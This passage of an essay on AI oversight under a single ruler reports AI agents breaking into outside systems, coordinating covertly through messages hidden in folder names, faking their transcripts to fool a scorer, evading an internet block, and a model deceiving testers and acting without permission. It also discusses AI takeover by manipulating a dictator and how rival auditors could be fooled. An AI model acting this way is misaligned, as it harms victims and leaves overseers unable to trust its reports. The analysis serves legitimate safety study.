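Once victims knew about the breaches, they had more success getting OpenAI to change its behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* describes Kwon's apology and his promise that OpenAI would notify victims immediately, even with incomplete information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Australia is considering making such reports compulsory, and OpenAI says it would welcome that.

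In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's announcement on 30 July concerned three organisations and misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had since searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins at Australian government websites and found none. Outsiders can't check this because nobody else has the transcripts.

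In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the clearest case of a developer catching a problem and acting on it before release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, sometimes giving a false account of what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

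OpenAI had also become faster at responding to its own alarms. On 20 September an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In June, staff had let a test continue after a similar warning.

The table sorts the cases by who found the failure. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

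| Failure | Who found it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The victim | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after the victim's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations | A government tester | The institute published the results |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a search prompted by the Hugging Face case | OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell the victim, and parliament held a hearing |
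| Breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models | The companies | They disclosed the breaches after the Hugging Face case |
| Agent reaching a public chatbot | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the run the same day and paused other work on its strongest models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's deception and overreach | OpenAI | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Developers found most of these failures, which gives some reason to hope that a victor would find its own. They have the transcripts, which outsiders mostly lack. But at least one of their discoveries came from a search prompted by a victim going public. OpenAI then made its two most cautious decisions in September, when it was already facing subpoenas and angry governments. It may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of another scandal, or both, and the published accounts don't show which.

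The table can't include failures that nobody found or that a developer found and kept quiet about. Almost everything known about the last four rows comes from the companies themselves. Six rows are far too few to estimate how often a developer would correct itself if nobody were watching.

### Competitors are a different kind of check

None of these discoveries came from a competitor. Competitors may even have made safety harder, as the race models in the previous section would predict. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply to its models. The earlier policy had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The company said that if a careful developer stopped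 while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

A victor with no competitors would no longer have that reason. It is also hard to dismiss as an excuse, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Both seem to have wanted more time than they were willing to take alone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during this competition, but it lost little by doing so, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

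Aviation shows more clearly how competitors and other outsiders can have opposite effects on safety. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, whose new A320neo was selling fast. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China's aviation regulator grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and others soon followed. The American regulator, which had let Boeing do much of its own safety certification, grounded it two days after China did.

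China's government is not elected, but its regulator was independent of Boeing and could stop the company's planes from flying in China. If a victor ruled only one country, foreign regulators could similarly restrict his AI, at least by banning it from their own hospitals and power grids. They could also complain about break-ins, as Australia did. A victor who ruled the world would have removed these regulators along with his competitors.

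In principle, a ruler could get rid of his AI company's competitors but still let newspapers report accidents and let victims sue the company. He would have to accept a good deal of political risk for the sake of safety, because a journalist who can investigate a faulty model can also investigate how he took power, and a court that can order the company to hand over documents may start giving orders to him.

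### What happened when nobody could complain

No country has yet run advanced AI without any outside checks. The closest evidence comes from older hazardous industries, such as mining and nuclear power, in places where the people responsible had little to fear from inspectors or the public.

In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that the worker death rate at Chinese companies with senior managers who had previously held high government posts was two to three times as high as at other Chinese companies. Connected companies might do more dangerous work, so Fisman and Wang also looked at changes within the same company and found the same pattern.

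Connected companies received fewer reports of serious safety violations than other companies, but only in years without a fatal accident. Their connections therefore seem to have helped them avoid the cost of safety measures beforehand, but not the blame after somebody died. Fatal accidents also reduced connected companies' share prices, and well-connected executives tended to leave afterwards. A ruler's own AI project would have better connections than any of these companies, and the ruler wouldn't have to resign after an accident.

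The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces where safety officials could win promotion only by meeting safety targets. This is encouraging for a ruler who wants careful subordinates, but the targets also gave officials a reason to hide deaths. In a 2017 paper, Fisman and Wang studied the "death ceilings" that China introduced in 2004, which set each province a yearly limit for various kinds of accidental death. Many provinces reported totals just below the limit and very few just above it, which suggests that some officials were underreporting deaths.

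Soviet nuclear history shows how much can depend on whether foreigners notice an accident. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, many only after months of exposure. The fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not admit to the accident until 1989. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, some Western experts refused to believe him. American intelligence had heard reports of the accident by about 1960 but kept them secret, which suggests that even a rival may have reasons not to disclose a failure.

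The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, its fallout set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Swedish officials asked Moscow what had happened, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

Secrecy also helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor's control rods, which operators lower to shut it down, could briefly increase its power under some conditions. Engineers had seen this happen in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania. The designers promised changes but did not make them in time, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous the fault was. When Soviet experts explained the disaster to an international meeting later in 1986, they mostly blamed the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers largely accepted this, then put much more weight on the design in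 a revised report in 1992, with better information. An outside inquiry into an AI company could go wrong in the same way if it had to rely on what the company chose to hand over.

Democracies also hide information about accidents. Less than two weeks after the explosion at Mayak, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report on the causes secret, and it was not released until 30 years later. But his government banned the sale of milk from nearby farms within days and published a summary of the inquiry the next month. Unlike the Soviet government, which concealed the whole accident at Mayak, Macmillan could conceal only embarrassing details.

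Comparisons across countries support the same conclusion, but less strongly than these stories might suggest. The economist Matthew Kahn studied deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002, and found fewer deaths in democracies. Richer countries also had fewer deaths, although they suffered about as many disasters. Most rich countries in his data were democracies, so it is hard to tell how much their political system contributed. An earthquake is also a poor comparison for an AI accident, because nobody can keep it secret and no government caused it.

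Comparing industrial accidents is harder still, since governments supply most of the figures. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that the most authoritarian governments exaggerate yearly economic growth by about a third. A regime that overstates its growth may well understate its accidents too. If so, a study that relied on official statistics could miss even a large difference between regimes.

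Unaccountable governments have sometimes greatly improved safety. China's official count of coal-mining deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by the late 2010s, and hidden deaths are unlikely to explain the whole fall. Chinese airlines also went more than 11 years without a fatal crash, from 2010 to 2022. James Fallows' *China Airborne* (2012) gives some of the credit for safer flying to American regulators and Boeing, who helped China adopt international standards, so aviation isn't a clean example of a government improving safety without outsiders.

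In both cases the leaders knew about the danger, and people elsewhere had already worked out how to reduce it. Miners had learned to ventilate coal mines long before 2002. A victor trying to align a superintelligence would have no country to copy, and might not learn that there was a problem.

### How bad news gets lost on its way to a ruler

A ruler who punishes failure gives his subordinates a reason to hide it. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for that year, but later revised the figure to about 200 million. The state took its share based on the inflated figures, which left many villages without enough to eat.

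In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao Zedong a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter among the leadership, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The campaign against Peng's supposed allies made other officials even more reluctant to report shortages, and the famine grew worse. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

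Bad news can fail to reach the ruler even if nobody lies outright. Suppose an engineer discovers that the ruler's newest model has been deceiving its testers, and the news has to pass through four officials. If each official has a 70% chance of passing it on, the ruler has a 24% chance of hearing it. If each has a 90% chance, the ruler's chance rises to 66%. Each official might have a respectable reason for waiting, such as wanting more evidence before alarming the ruler. Kwon gave much the same explanation for OpenAI's delay in telling Australia.

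Information also spread poorly inside OpenAI. An internal team saw agents using the message board in late May, but nearly six weeks later the leaders responding to the crash did not understand what was happening. An engineer who had to tell a dictator that the AI guarding his palace was untrustworthy would have much more to fear than OpenAI's staff, who risked an awkward meeting at worst.

The ruler can try to make bad news safer to deliver. He could promise to reward people who report faults, or to let engineers write to him without going through their managers. People may find these promises hard to believe, since he could break them whenever a report displeased him. Keeping them for years would make them more credible, but he might need the early reports most.

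An AI inspector might help a ruler learn about safety failures, because it has no career or family to protect. It could read every engineer's test results and tell him about a faulty model the same afternoon. An honest one would give him better information than Mao had. But he would depend on that AI to report faults in other AI systems, including copies of itself.

### Harari's argument that one person is easier to manipulate

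In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships may be especially vulnerable to a takeover by AI. An AI might need to manipulate only one person in a dictatorship, whereas an AI that learned to manipulate a democratic president would still face opposition from the legislature, the courts and the press.

Harari imagines a security algorithm waking a dictator at four in the morning to warn him that the defence minister is about to assassinate him. The algorithm asks permission to kill the minister first. The minister has always seemed loyal, but the algorithm says it has heard him talking to the assassins. The dictator can't easily check this, because he relies on the same system to tell him what his ministers are doing. If he gives the order, he will have had the minister killed on the algorithm's word, and he will probably have to trust it again next time.

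An AI might find it harder to gain control of the army in a democracy than in a dictatorship, because it would have to persuade more people. If it has a 50% chance of persuading any one decision-maker, such as a dictator, its chance of persuading all of five independent people or institutions is about 3%. But they may not be independent. Five officials who take advice from the same model, or belong to the same party, could all fall for the same argument, and the chance could be close to 50% again.

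Harari's argument also assumes that a dictator is no harder to persuade than anyone else. Some dictators survive because they are extremely suspicious, and they might refuse to hand over an army to anyone, including an AI. But an AI can also exploit suspicion, since the four o'clock call would work best on a ruler who already half believed that his ministers were plotting.

Harari compares the danger with the career of Sejanus, who commanded the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard. After Tiberius withdrew to Capri, Sejanus controlled much of the information that reached him and used it to destroy rivals. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius learned the truth when his sister-in-law Antonia sent a trusted slave to Capri with a letter. The warning reached Tiberius because it bypassed Sejanus, and he had Sejanus executed in AD 31.

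### Whether rival AI auditors could replace outsiders

A ruler could try to create a second channel of his own by setting AI auditors against each other. One system would run the army, and two others, with different designs and training, would search for its faults. Each auditor would earn a reward for exposing faults, including those in the other auditor's work. This would extend Davidson's proposal that two companies' models search each other for secret loyalties.

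The auditors would have to remain separate, and the attack on Hugging Face shows how difficult that can be. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they created a message board by hiding messages in folder names, and agents running on two different OpenAI models used it. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during one stage of the attack quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but they thought it would help their shared effort to cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers.

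Those agents were all trying to pass the same test, whereas auditors rewarded for exposing one another would have a reason to refuse such invitations. At least one agent did decline to join the attack. The two models also came from the same company, and models from different companies might cooperate less readily.

The auditors would also need records they could trust. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained passages an agent had successfully faked. The faking was small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not their human overseers. An auditor could still miss a serious fault if it relied on transcripts that the army's AI could edit. The ruler would need to keep the originals on machines that none of the systems could reach,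 and have people guard them.

The ruler would then need a way to decide which auditor to believe. If one reported that the army's AI was disloyal and the other denied it, he could ask each for evidence that his engineers could check. That would often work with early AI, but much stronger AI might produce evidence that the engineers couldn't judge. He could also occasionally plant known faults and see which auditor found them, but a capable auditor might learn to recognise the planted faults and report only those.

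Rewarding auditors for finding faults could also lead them to invent faults or exaggerate small ones, much as informers in a dictatorship sometimes denounce innocent people. If the ruler shut down every accused system, he would lose reliable ones and his army would soon stop working, but if he ignored too many accusations, he might miss a true one.

Even if auditors and engineers agreed that the AI running the army was unsafe, the ruler might put off repairing it because it would still be keeping him in power. A court or a foreign government could make him repair it, if any still had the power to do so.
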